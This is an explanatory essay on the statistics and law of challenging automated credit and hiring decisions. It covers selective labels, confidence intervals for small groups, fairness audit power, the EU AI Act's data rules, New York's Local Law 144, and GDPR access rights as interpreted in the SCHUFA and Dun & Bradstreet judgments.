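A bank's past loans went only to people it approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. It also affects fraud detection if officials learn the truth only about the claims they investigate.

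When a bank replaces loan officers with a model, the developer can find some of the model's wrong refusals by checking the old loans for people who repaid but whom the model would have refused. Once the model makes the decisions, the bank can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so later validation sets contain less and less of this evidence.

In an invented example, 1,000 people applied to a bank for loans. Loan officers approved 600 of them, and 540 repaid. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 had a short credit history. The officers approved 50 of these, and 35 repaid. The table gives estimates of how many applicants would have repaid if the bank had lent to them all.

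| Approach | All 1,000 applicants | The 200 with a short history |
|---|---|---|
| Count only approved borrowers | 90% | 70% |
| Reweight by length of history | 87% | 70% |
| Assume nothing about the refused | 54% to 94% | 17.5% to 92.5% |

The first row follows what lenders call the "known good-bad" approach, which treats approved borrowers as the whole population. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn that testing a model on a different population from the one it will be used on can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness.

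Reweighting uses each approved borrower to represent similar applicants whom the bank refused. The bank approved a quarter of the applicants with a short history, so each of the 50 approved borrowers in that group counts four times. This corrects the overall figure but leaves the figure for the short-history group at 70%, because reweighting assumes that the 150 refused applicants would have repaid as often as the 50 approved ones.

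Coston and colleagues use another remedy, extrapolation, in which a model trained on the approved borrowers predicts the missing outcomes. They found that this could produce smaller gaps between groups than reweighting. The result is less useful to a refused applicant, because a test against predicted outcomes partly measures whether two models' predictions match, and both models may have been trained on the same approved borrowers.

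Both remedies assume that, among people with the same recorded features, approval had nothing to do with whether they would repay. Loan officers who meet applicants can easily break this assumption. If they chose the 50 people with the best contracts, and the file doesn't record contracts, the other 150 would probably have repaid at a rate below 70%. If the officers chose carelessly, 70% may be about right. Both remedies have little relevant data to use if the old process refused everyone of a certain kind, as the second bank refused everyone with less than two years in the same work.

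The bank can get direct evidence by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lends to 100 of them and 60 repay, it can be 95% confident that between 50% and 69% of that group would repay. The other 40 loans lose the bank money and harm the borrowers who default. Smaller loans would limit the damage, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

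Without such evidence, the bank cannot cite its record with approved borrowers as proof that its refusals were right. This gives the applicant only limited help, because the missing records are not evidence that she would have repaid. In the example, correcting for the missing records lowered the estimated repayment rate.

### Enough cases like the applicant's

Suppose two lenders have each refused a taxi driver a loan. One lender's validation set contains 20 people similar to him, and its model was wrong about 3 of them. The other's contains 2,000 similar people, and its model was wrong about 300. Both models have an error rate of 15% among similar cases, called the local error rate, but the second lender's estimate is far more reliable.

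The Wilson interval measures how much more. It contains every true error rate that lies within about two standard errors of the observed one. For an observed rate $\hat{e}$ among $n$ cases, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{e} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A simpler formula from introductory textbooks, $\hat{e} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})/n}$, works badly for small groups. For 3 errors in 20 it gives an interval that starts below zero.

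| Errors | Similar cases | Observed error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| 300 | 2,000 | 15% | 13.5% to 16.6% |

Suppose each lender's model is wrong about 8% of people overall. With 20 cases, the interval includes 8%, so the driver cannot show that the model does worse for people like him. It also includes 30%, so the lender cannot show that the model does equally well. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. The driver fails if he must prove that the model is unusually inaccurate for people like him, and the lender fails if it must prove that its error rate for them is below 20%. Even if the model had made no mistakes in the 20 cases, the lender would have passed only narrowly.

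With 2,000 cases, the driver can show that the model is wrong about people like him nearly twice as often as about people in general. The lender can also show that the model is right about at least 83% of people like him. A lender that had promised to keep errors below 20% in every group could say it had kept its promise.

However, a high local error rate doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. If a lender approves 2,000 people whom it correctly rates as 85% likely to repay, it should expect 300 of them to default. The driver should compare the observed errors with the number the model's scores predict. If the scores predicted 160 errors and there were 300, the scores are misleading for people like him.

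Those 300 defaults would be mistaken approvals, but a man who was turned down needs to know how often the model is wrong when it refuses people like him. Suppose it would have refused 8 of the 20 similar borrowers, and all 3 errors were among those 8. The error rate among refusals would be 37.5%, with an interval from 14% to 69%, making it the least precise of the figures.

All these intervals are calculated as if the cases were independent draws from the same kind of people. If the 20 similar borrowers all drove taxis in a town where the airport closed, their defaults had a common cause, and the uncertainty about drivers elsewhere is much larger than the formula gives.

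### Choosing the comparison group in advance

The driver's lawyer might compare him with other taxi drivers, people who recently started their current work, or tenants who have one previous loan. Each group has its own error rate, and anyone who calculates them all before choosing a group can usually find one that supports their argument.

Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of people of every kind. An expert tries 20 definitions of "similar", each of which picks out a different set of 20 people. There is about a 31% chance that the model made 5 or more errors in at least one of these groups. With 5 errors, the interval runs from 11% to 47%, so the model appears significantly worse for that group when it isn't. The lender could search the same way, with a 98% chance of finding at least one group with no errors. Real groups overlap, which makes both chances somewhat lower.

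This can happen without anyone cheating. A driver who hears that the lender wrongly refused a colleague may define the group by what the two of them have in common. The colleague's case then counts as evidence for a pattern the driver drew from it.

The two sides can prevent this by settling the comparison before either of them looks at the outcomes:

1. The driver picks the features that define the group from his own file, for example drivers with under three years in the work who asked for less than £10,000. Distance measures are an alternative if the lender fixed them before the complaint.
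2. The two sides set a minimum number of cases, such as 100, and list which conditions they will drop, and in what order, if there are fewer.
3. They write down the period, the kind of error that counts and the rate they will compare it with.
4. The lender runs the count once and discloses the result, whichever side it favours.

It matters that the driver picks the features, because a lender that draws up its own list of groups may never think of recently self-employed drivers.

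If somebody has already searched the data for a suspicious group, the expert can disclose every group tried and use wider intervals. For 20 groups, a standard correction raises the confidence level from 95% to 99.75%, and the interval for 5 errors in 20 cases then runs from about 7% to 58%, which includes 8%. Alternatively, the expert can search one half of the validation set for a suspicious group and test that group on the other half. This leaves only half the data for the test, which is a serious problem when the group is small.

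Agreeing on the group in advance prevents either side from choosing one because its results favor their case. It does not solve the reference class problem, so the agreed group can still be a poor match for the driver.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act's "testing data" is the closest equivalent of the validation sets discussed above. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, all three kinds of data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The table matches other parts of the article to what a validation set needs.

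| What the data must cover | Wording in Article 10 |
|---|---|
| The people the system judges | "appropriate statistical properties", including for the persons or groups concerned |
| The place | the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" |
| Enough cases | an assessment of "availability, quantity and suitability" |
| The right outcomes | assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" |
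| Missing cases, such as refused applicants | "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance |

The article doesn't mention the age of the data, but a separate provision, which Frohnapfel and colleagues quote, requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". That is hard to demonstrate with old cases alone. A passage in the Act's introductory recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, extends the quality requirements to labels, so a provider cannot assume that its records of who defaulted are correct.

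It is debatable how far "sufficiently representative" protects an unusual individual. The self-employed applicant can point out that Article 10 refers to "persons" as well as groups, and that the bank intends to use the system on people like her. She can argue that the bank should therefore have enough data about such people, or at least have noticed that it doesn't. The bank can answer that "sufficiently" sets no number, that the system's purpose is to assess applicants in general, and that 17 cases may be exactly as many as a representative sample would contain. It can add that no dataset has many cases for every combination of 20 features.

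The text contains no right to a minimum number of similar cases, so the bank has the better argument if she claims one. Her stronger claim is that the provider did not properly assess its data. Article 10 requires the system's developer to assess whether there is enough data and to identify gaps that prevent compliance. A provider that never counted the recently self-employed will find it difficult to show that it did this properly. Proving a breach would show that the bank's evidence is poor, but it would not show that she would have repaid.

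Frohnapfel and colleagues find firmer support for individuals in the Act's rules on technical documentation and instructions for use, which refer to performance for specific persons. They interpret these rules as requiring providers to evaluate accuracy for individuals as well as for whole datasets. However, a provider prepares these documents before it knows who will apply, so it can report how the model performs for recently self-employed people, but not for a particular applicant.

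Responsibility can also shift from the developer to the bank. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that an organisation using a high-risk system must use it only for its intended purpose, with input data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose. If a developer sold the second bank a model meant only for people with two years in the same work, and the bank dropped that rule, the bank could not blame the developer for the results.

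### The missing European standards

Refused borrowers cannot yet rely on these requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply to credit scoring and other stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards that would turn words like "representative" into tests are unfinished. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work.

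The data standard, prEN 18284, is still a draft. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, it will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlined a June 2025 version with a chapter on using datasets, including the "semantic independence of testing data". This presumably means that test cases should not be near-copies of training cases, as a second loan to the same borrower might be. Davenport, who convenes the drafting group, also asked for more outside help, especially on governing datasets over their lifetime.

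Work on standards for accuracy is also unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list dated July, shows ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard for measuring how well systems classify cases, as under development. The standard would suit a model that sorts applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that a 2022 version already exists and that the new one will replace it.

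CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Under the exceptional procedure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the drafters address any comments in the next version. If a consumer group objects to a weak test of representativeness, that test could therefore be published and corrected only in the next version.

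A published standard will gain legal weight under the Act only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will first check whether each standard accurately reflects the law and submit it for listing if it does. Once a standard is listed, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching requirements. If the data standard requires a minimum number of cases for each kind of applicant, people with few matches in the records can cite that number. If it requires only correct proportions, a bank could meet it with a validation set of 1,000 that contains 20 people like the self-employed applicant.

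## What a fairness set must represent

Twenty similar cases are also too few to show whether a system treats two groups differently. Suppose an employer's software selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group for interview, and 4 of 20 from another. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group:

$$\frac{4/20}{300/1{,}000} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} = 0.67.$$

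Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use in hiring cases, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that the group is at a disadvantage, so the software fails. Selecting one more person from the small group would have raised the ratio to 0.83, and the software would have passed.

Chance alone can easily produce a difference of one person. The table shows how often the rule gives a misleading result, assuming the software selects exactly 30% of the larger group.

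| People in the smaller group | Chance of failing if the software's true rate for them is 30% | Chance of passing if its true rate for them is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 37% |
| 200 | 3% | 9% |

With 20 people, a rejected applicant can't rely on the 0.67, and the employer could not have relied on the 0.83.

### Who should be in the set

An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, but some applicants decline to say and some organisations never ask. The auditor can estimate membership from names or addresses, but mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose software selects 30% of men and 20% of women, and the auditor puts a quarter of each sex in the wrong group. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the measured rates become 27.5% and 22.5%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

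The fairness set should also consist of real applicants from the place where the organisation uses the system. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained models on mortgage applications from one part of Boston, using methods meant to even out approval rates between groups. For one model, the gap in approval rates between groups was 8.7 percentage points there but 30.6 points in another part of the city.

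The choice of test cases can also hide a gap. In another experiment, the same researchers randomly divided mortgage data into training and test cases ten times. One type of model had an average gap of 20 points between men and women, about twice that of the three alternatives. But on one division, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that division would make the model with the largest average gap look like the fairest. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the test cases before seeing any results, or by averaging over many divisions.

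People belong to several groups at once, and a system may disadvantage only people in a particular combination of them. Here is an invented example with 100 applicants in each combination of race and sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30% |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30% |
| Overall rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The software selects Black women half as often as white women, an impact ratio of 0.5, but an audit by sex alone or by race alone gives a ratio of 1.0. To find this disparity, the auditor needs enough people in every combination of sex and race.

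A sample that mirrors the population may include almost nobody from a small group. In an example from *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a system is allowed to fail for at most 5% of people. It fails for 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the population and for 2% of everybody else. The system has an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 people, because only about four of them belong to the group. It almost always passes an audit of 1,600. To check the group separately, a proportional audit would need 31,200 people to include about 312 from the group. An auditor who can sample the group directly could use those 312 and a moderate number of others.

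### How large a gap an audit can find

The power of an audit is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap it can reliably find. "Reliably" usually means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people with selection rates near $p$, it is approximately

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

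The table applies the formula to an employer that selects about 30% of applicants and has 1,000 people in the larger group.

| People in the smaller group | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29 percentage points |
| 100 | 13 percentage points |
| 200 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 6 percentage points |

With 20 people, the audit can reliably detect a disadvantage only if the software selects almost nobody from the group. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of 6 percentage points at this selection rate, and reliably detecting a gap that small takes roughly 900 people in each group.

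Comparing error rates requires even more people, because only some of them count toward each rate. A hospital checking whether its model misses more sick patients in one group than in another can use only the patients who were actually sick.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested how well an audit of medical risk models works with small groups. They used simulated patients, so their results describe the audit, not real hospitals. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, including race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of these. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

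Their general power table is inconsistent. For groups of 1,000, it lists a minimum detectable difference of 4.6 percentage points but only a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. An audit with an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points would have about an 86% chance of detecting one of 5 points. The two columns appear to count different people. The 15% chance fits a test that counts only sick patients, if they make up about 15% of each group, while the 4.6 points is closer to what a test on all 1,000 patients would give.

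If we recalculate with the 30% rate that Roy and colleagues use elsewhere, the minimum detectable difference for the median group of 308 patients is about 10 percentage points when the rate is calculated over all of them, and about 27 when it is calculated over only 15%. The 27-point figure is the relevant one for missed illnesses.

The separate calculations for each characteristic are correct. The error rates of different age groups differed by 11 points on average, but the gap was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 sick patients, so the minimum detectable difference was 33 points and the audit could not have been expected to find a gap of 11. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three sick patients, and the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 102 points, which is larger than any possible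 gap.

The formula can be too pessimistic, because Roy and colleagues assume both groups are as small as the smallest one. The gap by disability averaged 9.5 points and was significant for all 16 diseases, although the formula gave a minimum detectable difference of 17 points. Still, they are right that auditors should print this minimum beside each result. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a clean result means there is no gap or there were too few patients to find one.

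### Tests that allow for the size of a group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose replacing fixed cutoffs such as four-fifths with a test that adapts to the size of the group:

1. Count the people the system selected and rejected in the group, and do the same for everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between the selection rates.
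3. If any count is lower, use a Bayesian method. Start by treating every possible split of people among the four categories as equally likely, then update this with the counts. Draw many plausible pairs of selection rates and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.
4. Report a disparity only if the interval excludes zero.

For the employer that selected 4 of 20, the interval runs from about 22 points below the larger group's rate to 12 points above it, so the test reports no disparity. It would report a disadvantage only if the software had selected one or none of the 20.

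The test can't detect a disadvantage in a very small group, however badly the system treats it. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. Popular jobs often have rejection rates this high, so even a large employer may have too few applicants from a minority to audit one vacancy.

Very large groups have the opposite problem. With 100,000 people in each group, an audit can reliably detect a gap of 0.6 percentage points, which few people would consider important. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) avoids this by testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets, rather than whether it exceeds zero.

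*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as "unresolved" if there is too little data to confirm a gap. Its measure of unfairness counts only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. For example, a gap of 10 points with an interval from 3 to 17 counts as 3, while the same gap with an interval from −4 to 24 counts as 0 because the interval includes zero.

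In the paper's simulations, a system approved 85% of qualified people in general but only 70% of those in certain groups. The audit confirmed this gap in about 9% of runs for groups with 5 qualified people and about 95% for groups with 120. In the German Credit data, an audit of about 31 overlapping groups, defined by sex, age and foreign-worker status, found an average of 0.3 significant gaps. The model may have been fair, but with 500 test cases split among so many groups, the audit would probably have missed most gaps.

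For an unresolved group, the paper suggests collecting more data, merging the group with others or adopting protections that don't depend on statistical significance. If someone suspects harm, it recommends looking at how the organisation makes decisions, which features it uses and what it has done in documented cases.

An employer should not be able to present an unresolved result as a pass, and a rejected applicant cannot present it as a failure. If an employer has few minority applicants, its result could remain unresolved for years. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring employers to combine several years of applications, as long as the software has not changed much.

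*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends that an audit report describe how the auditor sampled people and state how many people in each group had each outcome, so that readers can judge the result. The auditor should also set the acceptable margin before looking at the results and be free to reach an inconclusive verdict.

### When the computer changes the verdict

An audit can also give different verdicts on the same model and people. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, threshold and audit program fixed and varied how computers carried out the calculations. They used public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Their pass-fail tests used a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

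Ordinary differences in rounding changed few decisions. A faster number format changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another, and the two groups of people affected only partly overlapped. None of the planned tests changed its result. In a later check that weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on the other, which turned a pass into a failure.

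Compressed formats, which companies use to run large models cheaply, had larger effects. Zhang and Chu used a larger language model to predict which people had jobs. Switching from a 32-bit to an 8-bit format raised the share of people predicted to have jobs from 45% to 54% and narrowed the gap between men and women from 5.7 points to 4.2, so the model passed an audit it had failed. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions predict jobs for the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points and it failed. The compressed setups also used different software to run the model, so rounding may not be the only cause.

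No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. At the thresholds set in advance, every pass-fail verdict that did change had a confidence interval that included the 5-point limit, so the sample was already too small to settle the verdict. An auditor should therefore test the version that people face, but sample size is usually the greater concern.

Rounding is also an unlikely explanation for the self-employed applicant's refusal. Her score was 0.03 below the threshold. In the models most like a bank's, those trained on tables of data, ordinary rounding changed a decision only if the score was within 0.0014 of the threshold.

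### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to audit the software they use to screen candidates. The city planned to start enforcing this requirement on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* prohibits employers from using such a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate each category's selection rate and impact ratio.

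The rule handles two of the earlier problems fairly well. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that auditors must cover sex, race and ethnicity separately, as well as combinations such as Black women. They must also use "historical data", meaning records from the tool's actual use, although the rule also allows other test data.

New York City's audit rule handles small groups less well. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets the auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* explains that the auditor must justify leaving the category out and still report its number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate. The audit must also state how many people it left out because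 their category was unknown.

A group's share of the data is a poor measure of whether it is large enough to audit. Among 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 falls below 2%, although an audit could reliably detect a gap of about 3 points. Among 500 applicants, a group of 12 is above 2%, so the auditor must calculate its impact ratio even though selecting one person more or fewer would change its selection rate by 8 points. JD Supra notes that the rule's tables include samples as small as four people and recommends caution with such figures. A limit based on the minimum detectable difference would be more sensible.

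So far, the law's record mostly concerns missing audits. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found only one. The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a Comptroller's statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). As a result, applicants often didn't know that software had screened them.

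Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. For now, a rejected applicant in New York can't assume that an audit exists, and even a published audit shows only how the tool treated groups.

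### From a group to one person

Suppose an audit large enough to leave no doubt about the gap shows that an employer's software selected 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women for interview. At the men's rate, 100 more women would have got an interview. The software rejected 800 women, so a rejected woman chosen at random has a 1 in 8 chance of being one of those 100, and the selection rates do not show which women they are.

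The true number of wrongly rejected women could also be higher. If the software wrongly selected 50 women, it must have wrongly rejected 150 to produce the same gap. The gap is a good reason to review the rejected women's applications, but it is not enough to reverse any individual decision.

A clean audit doesn't show that the software treated each person properly. The software could reject every woman with a career break, select more of the other women to make up the difference, and still have an impact ratio of 1.0. Unfair treatment of the recently self-employed could also be missed, because no standard audit compares them with employees.

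An auditor can instead search for groups that nobody thought to list. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method from educational testing. To check whether a bank's model misjudges people who are new to their work, the auditor sorts $n$ past borrowers by time in current work and finds each person's error, $R$, which is the prediction minus the outcome. The auditor then adds up the errors in that order, after subtracting the average error, $\bar{R}$, from each. The test statistic is the furthest the running total gets from zero:

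$$S = \max_{k}\left|\frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_{(i)} - \bar{R}\big)\right|,$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors have nothing to do with time in work, the total should stay fairly close to zero. A value of $S$ above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

A second version of the test uses squared errors to find people for whom predictions are erratic rather than consistently too high or too low. In Debelak's example, an essay-marking system might mark all non-native speakers down, or mark some accurately and others arbitrarily.

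Even this search would miss a group as small as the self-employed applicant's. With 1,000 borrowers and a standard deviation of 0.45, the running total has to move about 19 from zero for the search to detect a problem. The seventeen people in the group can move it by at most about 17, even if the model is completely wrong about all of them.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to connect group disparities to individual decisions. The method scores a candidate normally, then resets the protected features, such as sex and race, to a common baseline and scores the candidate again. With $s$ for the score and $x_{P \to 0}$ for the altered file, the effect of those features is

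$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0}).$$

The audit flags the decision if resetting the protected features moves the score across the threshold. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 after the reset, enough to advance.

Barach tested the method on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. Barach trained a model that used sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over. It advanced women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Yet resetting the protected features would have advanced only about 130 (0.9%) of the 14,653 people the model rejected. Even if all 130 were women, they would be fewer than 3% of the roughly 4,800 women it rejected.

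The paper reports that the size of the shift identified affected decisions with an AUROC of 0.963, where 1 is perfect. This figure is not very informative, because Barach defines an affected decision as one that changes when the features are reset, and the auditor can observe that directly. The paper also finds that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would reveal 55% of the harmed candidates, but an auditor could list all 130 by resetting the features.

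The choice of baseline also matters. Barach describes it as the most favoured group, but men's scores fell by an average of 7.5 points after the reset, which suggests the baseline was closer to an average candidate. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions in total. Correcting them all would have advanced about 130 rejected people and rejected about 1,040 who had advanced. Women's impact ratio would have risen to 0.449, largely because fewer men would have advanced, but it would still have been far below 0.80. The remaining gap came from features such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women on average.

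As Barach acknowledges, the method can miss discrimination that works through features the auditor did not reset. If a model lowers scores for career breaks, changing "female" to "male" may have no effect on a mother's score. The experiments also did not use a real hiring system.

Within these limits, a flag gives an individual candidate much stronger evidence than any impact ratio does. It shows that the employer's software would have advanced her if it had recorded a different sex, race or age group, but not that she was the best candidate. The lack of a flag would not show that the self-employed applicant's 0.47 was a good estimate, because her complaint is about how little the bank knows about people like her. An applicant can't run this test without access to the software and a list of the features it uses.

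## Rights to the evidence needed for a challenge

The bank holds nearly all the evidence that could help the self-employed applicant: her file, the model, the outcomes of the 17 similar borrowers and any audit results. It has little reason to share this evidence with someone challenging its decision, so what she sees depends largely on the law. The table shows her legal position if she lives in the European Union and the bank's software made the decision alone.

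| Ground | What she needs to see | Does EU law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the file | Her data as the bank used them, and the result with correct data | Yes for the data, partly for the result |
| Relevant fact the model ignored | How the model used her data, and a way to submit the new fact | Largely yes |
| Model instability | How many comparably good models would approve her, and the tolerance | Not expressly |
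| Uncertain prediction or sparse region | The number of similar borrowers, their outcomes and the margin of error | Not expressly |
| Discrimination | Results by group, and her own result with her sex or ethnicity altered | Not expressly |

### What data protection law gives her

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an applicant refused by a bank can get a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her and find out where the bank got it. The bank must normally provide this free of charge and within a month. Article 16 requires the bank to correct mistakes in the data. She has both rights whether a person or a program refused her.

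Article 22 adds rights against decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

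In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Credit bureaus had argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only calculate the score and the lender makes the decision. In this case, a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which disclosed the score and roughly how its method worked but withheld the weights as a trade secret. If Article 22 had covered only the lender, nobody would have owed the customer a useful explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

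Lenders who treat a score as one factor among several can still dispute how heavily they rely on it. Stewart points out that the judgment also does not settle whether people can test the system.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that an agency could comply by explaining how far different data would have changed the result.

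The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse disclosure. An agency that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

Together, the judgments help a person whose file contains a mistake. If the bank wrongly lists a car loan, the applicant can see the entry, have it corrected and ask how much it mattered. The judgments help much less when an estimate is wrong for other reasons, because an accurate explanation of how the model reached 0.47 is not evidence that 0.47 is right.

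### Readings that the courts have not confirmed

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people most of what they need to challenge an automated decision. They base this on the wording of Article 22 and on Recital 71, in the regulation's introduction, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

Their reading is easiest to accept for new evidence. A right to express a point of view would be nearly worthless if the applicant could not mention her two-year contract. But the regulation doesn't set how much weight a reviewer must give the contract, so the bank could read it and refuse her again.

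They also argue that an explanation can include access to the model, so that the person challenging the decision can enter different values and see how the result changes. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment partly supports this, since it accepts a description of how different data would have changed the result as an explanation. But it lets the company choose which changes to describe, so the company can pick ones that don't reveal a problem.

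Their case is weakest for model instability. They argue that she should learn how uncertain her own decision is, including how far comparably good models disagree, because Recital 71 also calls for appropriate statistical procedures. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties by themselves. The *SCHUFA* judgment gives Recital 71 some extra weight by repeating it when describing the safeguards national laws must contain. But a duty to build a model carefully does not require a bank to show her the results. For example, a bank could reduce its errors by averaging 100 models without telling anyone how much the models disagreed.

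Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest is meaningless without the evidence to exercise it. The Court reasoned similarly in 2025 when it tied the right to an explanation to the person's ability to challenge the decision. So far it has applied that reasoning to the workings of the system that made the decision. An applicant who asked for the votes of 100 other models would need the Court to extend it considerably.

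### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act deals with accuracy more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 11 requires the developer to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, and Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation that uses the system. None of these articles entitles the applicant to see a document.

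Frohnapfel and colleagues read the Act's documentation and instruction rules as covering accuracy for individuals, and recommend that developers report conflict ratios. But their quotations from both rules omit the words "or groups of persons", which follow the reference to specific persons. A developer can therefore argue that an accuracy figure for a group, such as the recently self-employed, is enough. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate".

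Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply. They acknowledge that a tool for checking every affected person goes beyond what the Act now requires of organisations that use these systems. If a developer followed their advice, the bank would learn that the applicant's ratio is 0.38, but she would still need a right to make the bank tell her.

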